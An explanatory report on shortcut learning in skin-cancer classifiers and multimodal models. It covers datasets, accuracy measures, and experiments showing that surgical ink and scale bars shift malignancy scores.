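# Shortcut learning when multimodal models classify malignant skin lesions from clinical photographs

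## The task, the images and the models

Skin lesion classification is the task of deciding from a picture whether a spot, lump or sore on the skin is malignant (a cancer) or benign. Engineers have trained neural networks to do this since the 1990s, mostly on magnified images from dermatology clinics. More recently, researchers have given the same task to large multimodal models (LMMs), such as GPT-4o, which take text and images together and produce text. Either kind of system can reach a correct answer by relying mostly on something other than the lesion, such as surgical ink next to it, a ruler, or the part of the body in view. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on something that accompanies cancer in some data but does not reliably accompany it where the model is used.

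### What "malignant" means and who decides

Three cancers make up most of the malignant class. Melanoma grows from the skin's pigment-producing cells, which also form ordinary moles, and this is partly why the two are hard to tell apart. Basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma grow from keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the skin's outer layer. The carcinomas are much more common, but melanoma accounts for most skin cancer deaths, according to the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which also puts survival above 95% when doctors catch melanoma early. Melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma each have an early form, called "in situ", that has not yet grown below the outer layer. Datasets usually count these early forms as malignant.

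A dermatologist examines the lesion first with the naked eye and often then through a dermatoscope, a lit lens held to the skin. The dermatologist also considers the patient's age, medical history and account of how the lesion has changed. If cancer remains a real possibility, the dermatologist does a biopsy, removing some or all of the lesion, and a pathologist settles the diagnosis by examining the tissue under a microscope.

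In *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, Chiou, Omiye and colleagues asked dermatologists to rank their diagnoses before the pathology results came back. The first-choice diagnosis correctly classified lesions as benign or malignant 79.3% of the time, but detected only 57% of melanomas. The dermatologists saw the patients in person, but the lesions were mostly ones they already thought worth a biopsy, so the easy cases were excluded.

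Doctors have less information when they see only a photograph. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) showed three dermatologists photographs of biopsied lesions, and their majority vote missed 29% of the cancers. This is a problem for model building because many published classifiers were trained on similar labels, which dermatologists agreed on from the image. Biopsy labels remove most of these errors. Daneshjou and colleagues cite earlier work by Hekler and colleagues, in which a melanoma classifier trained on consensus labels did significantly worse than one trained on pathology labels.

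Some lesions are neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant, so someone has to decide which class they belong in. The usual example is actinic keratosis, a rough sun-damaged patch that can turn into squamous cell carcinoma. Of the four classifiers that Chiou and colleagues tested, two count it as benign and two as malignant. Two models can therefore classify the same picture differently and both be correct by their own definitions.

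Relying on biopsy labels also biases which benign lesions a dataset includes, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that is plainly harmless. The benign lesions in a biopsy-proven dataset are therefore largely ones that worried someone. Clinicians also often take the photograph after the decision to biopsy, and the picture can show traces of that decision.

### Clinical photographs and dermoscopic images

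A clinical photograph is an ordinary camera picture of the skin. At Stanford's clinics, staff typically take it with a phone from about six inches (15 cm) away. The lighting depends on the room and whether they use a flash. At that distance, the picture includes surrounding skin and often enough of the body to recognize a neck or a scalp. It may also include clothing, jewelry, a ruler or pen marks.

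A dermoscopic image is a magnified picture taken through a dermatoscope, which supplies its own light and removes the reflection from the skin's surface so that structures below it become visible. Very little of the patient's surroundings fits in the frame. The typical artifacts (visible traces of how the image was made) therefore differ from those in clinical photographs. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) lists hair, gel bubbles and dark corners. The bubbles form in the fluid between the lens and the skin, and the corners are dark because a round lens doesn't fill a rectangular picture.

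A finding about dermoscopic images may not apply to phone pictures, or the reverse. For example, a classifier may respond to dark corners in dermoscopic images, but these seldom appear in phone pictures. Shirt collars can affect a model's output on phone pictures but don't appear under a dermatoscope. Ink and hair appear in both kinds of image, but at different scales and against different backgrounds, so researchers need a separate test to find out whether the effect carries over.

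Accuracy also differs between clinical photographs and dermoscopic images. MIDAS provides the cleanest comparison because Chiou and colleagues photographed the same lesions at 30 cm, at 15 cm and through a dermatoscope. DeepDerm, a classifier trained on both kinds of image, detected 17% of malignant lesions at 30 cm, 30% at 15 cm and 37% in the dermoscopic images. Moving the phone from 30 cm to 15 cm made a bigger difference than switching from 15 cm to the dermatoscope. ModelDerm, trained only on clinical photographs, did worse on dermoscopic images than on photographs. Both are image-only classifiers, so these results don't show how much an LMM's accuracy would change.

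### DDI and the ISIC Archive

Most of the direct evidence on LMMs and clinical photographs comes from a single small dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). Daneshjou and colleagues assembled it from lesions biopsied at Stanford between 2010 and 2020. It contains 656 photographs, 485 benign and 171 malignant, from 570 patients by Stanford University's count. Every label comes from a pathology report. The malignant images mainly show the three common skin cancers, but a few show rare ones such as Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin.

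DDI also records Fitzpatrick skin type (FST), a six-step scale of how skin responds to sun, which this literature uses as a rough measure of skin tone. Two dermatologists assigned it from clinic notes and photographs. The dataset uses three groups:

| Skin type | Benign | Malignant | Malignant, common diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FST I–II (light) | 159 | 49 | 42 |
| FST III–IV | 167 | 74 | 65 |
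| FST V–VI (dark) | 159 | 48 | 16 |

The light and dark groups were matched so that they could be compared. For each lesion on dark skin, the team looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, with the two photographs taken within three years of each other. Where no match existed, they accepted a similar diagnosis to keep the ratio of malignant to benign lesions. As a result, two thirds of the cancers in the dark group are uncommon diagnoses, against one in seven in the light group (last column), so a difference in accuracy between the groups may reflect rare diseases as well as skin tone. The middle group is an unmatched convenience sample.

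*Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, a review of public collections, adds that balance across three groups does not guarantee balance across six skin types, and that DDI is too small to train a model that works for all six. DDI is mainly used as a test set. Stanford University has since released DDI-2, with 665 photographs from 550 patients who identify as Asian. DDI-2 has annotations for surgical markings and rulers, so it is well suited to studying shortcuts.

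The ISIC Archive is the main source of dermoscopic images. Abhishek and colleagues report that it holds over 1.2 million images, including more than 120,000 public dermoscopic images. ISIC's own figure of over 500,000 public images includes other kinds of image too. The archive's labels vary in strength because diagnoses can be confirmed in different ways, including pathology and expert consensus on a single image. Each record can state which method was used. A survey covered 177 papers on outlining skin lesions by computer, and 168 of them used ISIC data. This largely explains why so much of what is known about shortcuts in dermatology concerns dermoscopic images.

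### How three kinds of model reach an answer

An image-only classifier is a neural network trained on labeled images to do a single task. For example, the version of DeepDerm that Daneshjou and colleagues built shrinks and crops each picture to 299 by 299 pixels, passes it through many layers of learned filters, and produces a malignancy score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the filters until the scores agree with the labels. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as "malignant". Nothing in the training requires the network to use the lesion and ignore the rest of the picture.

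A vision-language model (VLM), in the sense used here, is a model like CLIP, which has two halves: an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a long list of numbers, a vector. During training on hundreds of millions of captioned images, the two encoders learn to give a picture and its own caption similar vectors. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$
\text{sim}(I,T)=\frac{\phi_v(I)\cdot\phi_t(T)}{\|\phi_v(I)\|\,\|\phi_t(T)\|}
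$$

where $\phi_v(I)$ is the vector for image $I$ and $\phi_t(T)$ the vector for text $T$. To classify a lesion, one can compare the photograph with the phrases "a malignant skin lesion" and "a benign skin lesion" and take the closer one. A VLM of this sort writes nothing.

An LMM joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the photograph into vectors, which the language model processes along with the words of the prompt. The language model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It has no output reserved for "malignant", so the researcher has to extract the answer from these probabilities.

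Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, do it like this. The prompt contains the image, asks whether the lesion is benign or malignant, and supplies the opening of the reply, "The lesion is". They then read off how probable the model makes each of the two possible endings. Since a word may consist of several tokens, and every extra token lowers the total probability, they average the log-probability over the word's $L$ tokens:

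$$
S(\text{malignant})=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(w_t \mid \text{image, prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})
$$

Averaging the log-probabilities of a label's tokens can change which label the model selects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "benign" is one token with probability 0.5, while "malignant" is two tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying the token probabilities gives "malignant" 0.27, so the model selects "benign". Averaging the log-probabilities gives "malignant" −0.65 and "benign" −0.69, so the model selects "malignant". The score is still useful for detecting a shortcut, since one can add ink to a photograph and check whether the score changes, even if the selected label stays the same.

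Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) therefore took the answer from the text of the reply and resent the query when the format was wrong. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, which they call VLMs and this report calls LMMs. A written verdict is coarser than a score, so a cue can push a model well towards "malignant" without changing its answer.

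A zero-shot prompt asks the question without showing any labeled example images. A prompt with in-context examples first shows photographs of other lesions, each with the question and the correct answer, and then the lesion to be judged. The examples do not change the model's weights. This approach is attractive for a hospital because a handful of labeled pictures replaces the many thousands that ordinary training may need. However, the same model can behave differently with different prompts, so a claim that "the model uses ink" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

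### Measuring accuracy

Each classification of a biopsied lesion is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. Daneshjou and colleagues report rates for several raters on DDI. Multiplying these rates by the 171 malignant and 485 benign images gives counts for each outcome, which may be off by a few because the published rates are rounded. "HAM 10000" here is an image-only classifier named after the dermoscopic dataset it was trained on.

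| Rater | Malignant, called malignant | Malignant, called benign | Benign, called malignant | Benign, called benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM 10000 | 10 | 161 | 5 | 480 |
| ModelDerm | 62 | 109 | 82 | 403 |
| Three dermatologists (majority vote) | 121 | 50 | 160 | 325 |

Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the rater calls malignant. It is 6% (10 of 171) for HAM 10000 and 71% for the dermatologists. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that the rater calls benign. It is 99% for HAM 10000 and 67% for the dermatologists.

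Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here. HAM 10000 comes out on top with 75%, ahead of ModelDerm (71%) and the dermatologists (68%), although it misses nearly every cancer. Calling everything benign would score 74%. The F1 score avoids this by leaving out the benign lesions that the rater got right:

$$
F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}
$$

$TP$ is the number of malignant lesions called malignant, $FP$ the number of benign lesions called malignant, and $FN$ the number of malignant lesions called benign. The order reverses on this measure, with scores of about 0.54 for the dermatologists, 0.39 for ModelDerm and 0.11 for HAM 10000.

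All of these measures depend on the threshold. The ROC curve avoids choosing one by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. HAM 10000 has an AUC of 0.67 on DDI, slightly above ModelDerm's 0.65. It ranks the lesions tolerably well, but its threshold, carried over from dermoscopic test images, is higher than almost all the scores it gives these photographs, so it classifies nearly every malignant lesion as benign.

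A model that returns only a word has no threshold to vary, and Xu and colleagues compare predictive performance by F1. Their DDI test set has 104 images, split evenly between light and dark skin, and a quarter of the images are malignant. Each group has about 13 cancers, so detecting one more or one fewer changes that group's sensitivity by almost eight percentage points.

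## What makes a visual cue a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the team moved the shapes around, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

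A network could classify the training pictures correctly by at least three rules, based on shape, position or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so the usual test on a random held-back part of the data doesn't reveal which one the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes that test but fails on pictures from elsewhere. A hospital that holds back a fifth of its lesion photographs has the same problem, because that fifth shows the same ink and rulers as the rest.

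According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a classifier may settle on the wrong cue because it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended one. Both reasons seem likely to apply to skin lesions, since melanomas are hard to tell from odd-looking moles, while a line of purple ink looks much the same in every picture.

### Three conditions

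A cue has to meet three conditions to count as a shortcut. It goes with the label in some data (association). The model's answer depends on it (reliance). And where people use the model, the cue no longer goes with the label in the same way (failure). Association and failure both concern one ratio:

$$
\lambda=\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{malignant})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{benign})}
$$

Association means that $\lambda$ differs from 1 in some data. Failure means that $\lambda$ where the model is used is clearly different from its value in that data, for instance because it has dropped to 1. Reliance means that the model's malignancy score $S$ depends on the cue, so that $S(x_1)$ differs from $S(x_0)$, where $x_1$ and $x_0$ are the same photograph with and without the cue.

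Steinmann and colleagues use "spurious correlation" for an association in a dataset and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on it. Counting the rulers in a dataset therefore can't show that a model has a shortcut. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that researchers call features with such correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift.

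Failure requires an association to begin with, since a link that never existed can't break. Otherwise a cue can meet one condition without meeting the others:

| Example | Association | Reliance | Failure | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border, which the model ignores | yes | no | no | a missed diagnostic sign |
| Irregular border, which the model uses | yes | yes | no | a diagnostic sign in proper use |
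| A shift of a few pixels, which changes the answer | no | yes | no | an unstable model |
| Ruler, which the model ignores | yes | no | yes | a shortcut opportunity |
| Ruler, which the model uses | yes | yes | yes | a shortcut |

The term "shortcut opportunity" comes from Geirhos and colleagues, whose stars and moons are an example. They note that a convolutional network could not have used position, because it applies the same filters all over the picture. Position would still have been a shortcut opportunity in the training pictures.

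Some researchers define a shortcut without requiring that the model fail. For Steinmann and colleagues, someone first decides which features are relevant to the task, and a model that relies on any other correlated feature is using a shortcut, even if the correlation holds everywhere. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find what researchers object to in a spurious correlation. The objection was that it doesn't generalize to new data in 44% of the papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it is harmful in 28%, and that a human wouldn't use it in 18%. Some papers had several objections, and only 4% used a causal definition. The same cue can count as a shortcut under one objection but not another, which explains much of the disagreement over body site and skin tone.

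Bell and Wang also criticize the generalization objection because researchers rarely say which new data they mean, and no correlation holds in all possible data. For skin lesions, researchers can fix this by stating where and when the model will be used. The claim that ink is a shortcut, for example, is incomplete until it names a setting in which it can be checked, such as an app that people use before they see a doctor.

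### Confounding, leakage, noise and unequal accuracy

A confounder is a common cause of two things. Years of sun cause both rough, blotchy skin and skin cancer, so the two occur together although the blotches don't cause the cancer. Ink is linked to cancer through a chain of causes, not a common cause. The cancer makes the lesion look suspicious, so a doctor orders a biopsy and someone marks the spot. A clinic can break this link by changing when it marks lesions. Steinmann and colleagues use a chain of this kind to show that addressing confounders may not address every shortcut. They also advise against using "confounder" to mean a shortcut, as many machine learning papers do.

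Label leakage means training on information that won't be available when the model has to make its prediction. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm on Lesions* (Giannopoulos, Gillstedt and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swedish guideline that could cause it. When a dermatologist strongly suspects an invasive melanoma, the lesion gets a special label in all the patient's documents, so a model given those documents along with the photograph would also be given the dermatologist's opinion. This is leakage if the model is meant to help before a dermatologist has looked, but the label is ordinary clinical information if the model is meant to help afterwards. Leakage can also occur without a visible artifact. DDI has more photographs than patients, so a random split would probably put some patients in both the training and the test set, and a network could score higher by matching photographs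 of the same patient.

Image noise, such as blur or bad lighting, makes both malignant and benign lesions harder to see. It can become a shortcut only if it correlates with the label, for example because the cancer clinic has the worse camera.

A shortcut is one possible cause of unequal accuracy between groups. Geirhos and colleagues link some, but not all, unfair automated decisions to shortcut learning. A model may also do worse on dark skin because its training data contained few examples, or because the cancers in the test set are rarer ones, as they are in DDI. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a model could rely on rulers to the same extent in every group.

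### Ink, rulers and lesion size

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, count dermatologists' skin markings among the artifacts that can have a medical meaning but do not causally affect the outcome. The best argument for letting a model use ink is that a doctor who examined the patient made the mark, so it carries information. A hospital might run a model after the biopsy, for example to decide which samples the pathologist should see first. If its doctors always marked the worst lesions, the association between ink and malignancy would hold there.

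A model that relies on ink repeats the doctor's opinion, including any mistakes, and can't help a patient whose lesion nobody has marked. If the model is meant for use before the biopsy decision, relying on ink is clearly a shortcut. After that decision, ink may be a weak clue to malignancy anyway, because benign lesions that go to biopsy get marked too. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept clinical photographs with surgical markings on the similar reasoning that the markings were probably less of a problem when every lesion needed excision and none was benign.

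Rulers have a similar origin. According to *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020), doctors often want to show a reference for size once they have diagnosed a cancer. A ruler, like ink, could therefore be said to reflect an expert's judgment, but that judgment is harder to infer from a ruler because a clinic may put one in every picture for its records.

Lesion size is different because it is a diagnostic sign. *Segmentation and classification of skin lesions using hybrid deep learning method* describes the ABCD rule as covering asymmetry, border irregularity, color and diameter. A model that measures the lesion against the marks on the ruler is using the ruler as intended. But the association between size and cancer in a dataset may still depend on which lesions doctors biopsied. If doctors remove small lesions only when they look alarming, small lesions in the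 data will be malignant more often than small lesions in general.

It is also hard to show that a model uses a ruler to measure the lesion. Erasing the ruler removes both the object and the scale, so a changed answer does not show which one the model was using. A better test would keep the ruler and change the spacing of its marks. This should change the answer if the model measures the lesion, but not if it only responds to the ruler's presence.

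### Body site, sun damage and skin tone

Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from correlations that arise from the way people collect data. Body site involves both. Some parts of the body carry more risk of particular cancers, so a dermatologist who ignored body site would lose useful information. However, the risk depends on the patient. *Acral melanoma detection using a convolutional neural network for dermoscopy images* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports that acral melanoma, which grows on the hands and feet, is the most common type of melanoma in Asians. A model that learned the importance of body site mostly from European patients could give the wrong weight to the location of a mole on the sole of a Korean patient's foot.

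Data collection can then exaggerate the association between body site and malignancy. Yu and colleagues assembled 724 dermoscopic images of lesions on hands and feet, 350 of them melanomas. If someone merged these with a general collection that was 10% malignant and had few other images of hands and feet, nearly half of the hand and foot lesions would be melanomas, far more than a doctor would see in a clinic. A model may reasonably give body site some weight, but the part of its reliance that comes from how people built the dataset is a shortcut.

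Sun-damaged skin around the lesion can be defended as a cue on similar grounds, and dermatologists may well use it. A reported limitation of the close-up study of invasive and in situ melanomas is that its photographs showed too little surrounding skin to judge sun damage. But sun damage is evidence about the patient more than about the particular lesion. At a clinic for retired farmers, nearly everyone has it, whether their lesion is benign or malignant, so $\lambda$ is close to 1, and a model that raised its score for sun damage would raise it for nearly every lesion there.

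Skin tone is the most contentious case. Skin cancer is less common in people with dark skin, so a model that took tone into account could, in principle, give more accurate probabilities across the whole population. One objection is that biopsied lesions don't represent that population. In DDI, 24% of the lesions in the light group and 23% in the dark group are malignant, so tone alone is almost no help in telling which of these lesions are cancers. The other objection is that lower scores on dark skin will make the model miss more cancers there. Someone who judges correlations by their harm can reject this one for that reason, even where it holds statistically.

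Yet a model can't ignore skin tone altogether, because it has to judge the lesion's color against the surrounding skin. Pahde and colleagues warn that a network's internal representation of suspicious color patterns may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. Using skin tone as a reference for color seems fine, but using it as evidence of cancer is much harder to defend. If a model changes its answer when a photograph is recolored, either use could be the reason.

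### A ruler in numbers

Rieger and colleagues found some sort of measure in 13% of the malignant and 5% of the benign images in their ISIC data, by what they call a very rough count. Those were mostly dermoscopic images, so the figures may not fit clinical photographs. Suppose that they do, and that 25% of lesions are malignant, which is close to the share in DDI (in the data that Rieger and colleagues used it was about 11%). Among 2,000 lesions there would be:

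| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler in the picture | 65 | 75 | 46% |
| No ruler | 435 | 1,425 | 23% |
| All | 500 | 1,500 | 25% |

The first row is Bayes' rule:

$$
P(\text{malignant}\mid\text{ruler})=\frac{0.13\times 0.25}{0.13\times 0.25+0.05\times 0.75}\approx 0.46
$$

A ruler in the photograph nearly doubles the probability that the lesion is malignant, while the absence of one hardly changes it. The ruler alone is a poor classifier, since most malignant lesions are photographed without one and its AUC is only 0.54. But a network can slightly lower its training error by combining the ruler with information from the lesion.

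At a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, $\lambda$ is 1, so the chance of cancer given a ruler is again 25%. A model that had learned only the ruler rule would still give every patient a 46% chance of cancer. Among 2,000 lesions, it would in effect predict about 930 cancers, when there are 500.

A more realistic model combines the ruler with the lesion's appearance. If the two are independent within each class, the correct calculation for the training data multiplies the odds of cancer by $\lambda = 0.13/0.05 = 2.6$ when a ruler is present. A lesion with a 30% chance of being malignant on appearance alone has odds of 0.43. A ruler raises the odds to 1.11, a probability of 53%, so a model with a 50% threshold now classifies the lesion as malignant. The same happens to every lesion with a ruler whose probability on appearance alone is between 28% and 50%, and most of these are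 benign if the appearance-based probabilities are right.

In this simple model, the clinic's AUC would not fall, because every lesion gets the same boost and their order stays the same. Raising the threshold to 72% would cancel the effect. But if one nurse uses a ruler and another doesn't, only some lesions get the boost, for reasons unrelated to cancer. This changes their order, which no single threshold can correct. A shortcut can therefore do more harm in a clinic where the cue appears inconsistently than in one where it is always present.

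### How a multimodal model can acquire a shortcut

An LMM can have shortcuts even if it has never seen an image from DDI or been trained specifically to classify skin lesions, because the association only has to exist somewhere in its training data. Developers train these models on huge collections of images and text, much of it from the web. Steinmann and colleagues name careless scraping of web data as a source of spurious correlations, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that making a dataset larger doesn't remove the opportunities for shortcuts. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, add that modern datasets are too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

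None of these three sources studied skin lesions in LMMs, but the association might arise from image captions. Web pictures of a skin lesion next to a ruler probably come mostly from medical pages, with captions that name a disease, while harmless moles appear in many holiday pictures whose captions don't mention them. An image encoder trained to match pictures with captions could therefore associate rulers with the word "melanoma". The association might also come from text alone. A language model trained on many sentences about fair skin and sunburn as risk factors could give a higher malignancy score when the photograph shows fair skin.

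Companies rarely publish the training data of their commercial large multimodal models (LMMs), so outsiders usually can't check whether a cue such as a ruler was associated with malignancy in that data. With an image-only classifier, researchers can often count how many malignant and benign training images contain a ruler. With a commercial LMM, they can test whether the answer depends on the ruler and whether rulers appear more often with malignant lesions at a particular clinic, but they generally have to guess where the model got the association.

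The prompt is another possible source of shortcuts, and anyone can see the data in it. Suppose it contains two malignant and two benign in-context examples, and only the malignant ones happen to show ink. Ink then predicts the label perfectly within those four pictures, and the model could apply that rule to the next photograph.

Such coincidences are common in small sets. If a cue appears in half of all photographs, regardless of diagnosis, the chance that it perfectly separates two malignant from two benign examples, in either direction, is 2 in 16, or 1 in 8. A photograph has many such features, such as a hairy background, a flash reflection or a bit of clothing. With ten independent cues, the chance that at least one perfectly separates the four examples is $1-(7/8)^{10}$, or about 74%. With four examples of each class, it drops to about 8%. Adding examples makes an accidental match less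 likely, but it doesn't help if all the malignant examples come from a clinic that marks its cancers with ink.

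## Ink, rulers and other marks left by clinicians

Clinicians draw on the skin around a lesion, lay a ruler beside it, or cover it with a plaster. Several teams have tested whether these marks change a model's answer. The best tests compare pictures of the same lesion with and without the mark. Almost all of this evidence comes from dermoscopic images and image-only classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about multimodal models and phone pictures.

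### Why the marks follow suspicion

*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) states that clinicians usually apply ink, in red, blue, purple, green or black, to outline an area of interest. A plaster tends to cover a spot that someone has already cut or treated. Rulers and calibration charts are common in public image collections because many of the images were never meant for software, according to *OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026).

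A sensible clinical routine can create a strong association between a ruler and a diagnosis. *Computer-aided clinical image analysis for non-invasive assessment of tumor thickness* describes a German university hospital where one nurse photographed melanomas at admission with an ordinary digital camera, after shaving off any hair and placing a ruler beside each lesion. Every picture in that study shows a melanoma, so the ruler does no harm there. But if someone merged these pictures with photographs of harmless moles taken without a ruler, a model could separate the two classes perfectly by the ruler alone.

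Ink may also indicate how advanced a cancer is. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* included only melanomas but still mentions a theoretical risk that clinicians had outlined the more suspicious ones, such as thick melanomas. A model separating invasive from in situ melanomas could then use ink as a sign of invasion.

Some marks are associated with benign lesions. *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset of artifact labels, defines patches as colored adhesive markers placed near the lesion for the photograph. In the data used in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, patches occur only in benign images, and the classifier uses them as evidence for "benign". One therefore can't tell from the type of mark alone whether a model will treat it as evidence for a benign or a malignant lesion.

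### Ink on 130 lesions

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a convolutional network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device for the European market. The team took dermoscopic images of 107 benign nevi (moles) and 23 melanomas, once without ink and once with marks from a gentian violet surgical pen. They then made a third version by manually cropping the ink out of the marked images. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

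| Version | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Nevi called benign (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 90 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 49 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 104 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

With ink next to the lesion, the network classified 41 more nevi as melanomas. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity are far apart (76.0–89.8% without ink, 36.7–55.2% with it). The gain in sensitivity came from one additional melanoma and could easily be due to chance.

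This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on ink, because the team added the ink themselves, to every lesion. In the marked set $\lambda$ is therefore 1, and ink gives no information about the diagnosis. A classifier that ignored ink should have done about equally well on both sets. Framing and light always differ slightly between the two photographs of a lesion, but these differences should lower scores about as often as they raise them, and here the melanoma scores went up.

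The AUC fell much less than the specificity. The 23 melanomas and 107 nevi form 2,461 melanoma-nevus pairs, and the drop in AUC from 0.969 to 0.922 means that the network put about 192 of them in the wrong order, up from about 76. So the ink didn't raise all scores equally, and some nevi moved above melanomas in the ranking. *Skin Deep Unlearning* describes the result as strong bias that reduced both specificity and AUC. That is fair, but most of the damage comes from scores crossing a fixed threshold. As in the ruler example, a higher threshold could probably undo much of it, but only if the clinic inked every lesion.

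Cropping out the ink raised specificity to 97%, with 14 fewer false alarms than in the pictures that never had ink. If ink were the only problem, specificity should have returned to about 84%. Something else outside the lesion may have been raising the scores of benign nevi, or the network may do better when the lesion fills more of the frame. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because cropping removes the surroundings and also makes the lesion fill more of the frame. The fair measure of the ink effect is therefore the difference between the marked and unmarked pictures (41 nevi), not between the marked and cropped ones (55).

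Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used to train the network. This is the obvious explanation for the network's reliance on ink, which their experiment shows, but the experiment doesn't test it.

They also made heat maps, which color each pixel by how strongly the score responds to it, and these linked the blue marks to the false alarms. I would not put much weight on such maps.

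The change in the scores is much better evidence than the heat maps. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that another heat-map method, GradCAM++, consistently highlights the ruler in HAM10000 images because it responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges, which ink lines also have. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some heat maps stayed the same after researchers randomized the network's weights.

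The ink study advises keeping skin markings out of dermoscopic images that a network will analyze. Clinics can do this at no cost by taking the picture before marking the skin.

### Six scale bars

Dermoscopic images often include a scale bar, a printed or digital line with marks at known distances. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested how these bars affect Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier from FotoFinder trained on more than 150,000 images. They again used images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, and digitally pasted on scale bars from different manufacturers. This gave six sets with a bar and one without, 910 images in all. The versions of each image were identical apart from the bar, which would be impossible with separate photographs of the lesion.

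| | No bar | With a bar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% | 87.0–95.7%, no significant change for any bar |
| Specificity | 87.9% | 0–43.9% for four bars, no significant drop for two |
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.520–0.848 for two bars, no significant drop for four |

Without a bar, the classifier called 13 of the 107 nevi melanomas. With the four harmful bars, it called between 60 and all 107 nevi melanomas, depending on the bar. Sensitivity never exceeded 95.7% (22 of 23 melanomas), so the classifier still called at least one melanoma benign even with the bar that made it call every nevus a melanoma.

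At least two of the four harmful bars caused no significant drop in AUC. These bars seem to have raised most scores by a similar amount, which a higher threshold could correct. At an AUC of 0.520, however, the classifier ranks lesions hardly better than chance, so changing the threshold will not help.

Two of the six scale bars had no significant effect on specificity. Scale bars look much alike to people, so an auditor might test only one. An auditor who picked one of these six at random would have a one in three chance of choosing a bar with no significant effect, and might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores scale bars.

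It is unclear why the bars differed so much. Some designs may have been common in training images from clinics that mostly contributed melanomas. Alternatively, the classifier may give higher scores when a picture contains anything unfamiliar. In that case, the bars need not have been associated with melanoma in the training images, and the classifier would be unstable rather than reliant on a shortcut. FotoFinder could check the first explanation by counting scale bars in its training images. Outsiders could check the second by pasting a meaningless shape of the same size and contrast into the pictures.

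A scale bar also contains real information about the lesion's size. *GraphDerm* (2025) extracts it in a separate step. One model finds the ruler's pixels, and the software then measures how often two of those pixels lie a given distance apart. Evenly spaced marks produce peaks at regular distances, which can be used to calculate the number of pixels per millimeter. A classifier that receives this number can account for size without responding to the ruler. It might still respond to the ruler, however, so one would have to test for this unless the ruler is also removed from the picture.

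### Adding one artifact at a time

Drawing on patients is slow, and a pasted bar can look pasted. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, add artifacts with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in many small steps. Such a model can also edit an existing picture by redrawing part of it. Jin and Ghassemi have theirs introduce a single artifact into an image, which produces pairs that should differ only in that artifact. One simple way to summarize $n$ such pairs is the average change in the malignancy score:

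$$
\bar{\Delta}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[S(x_1^{(i)})-S(x_0^{(i)})\right]
$$

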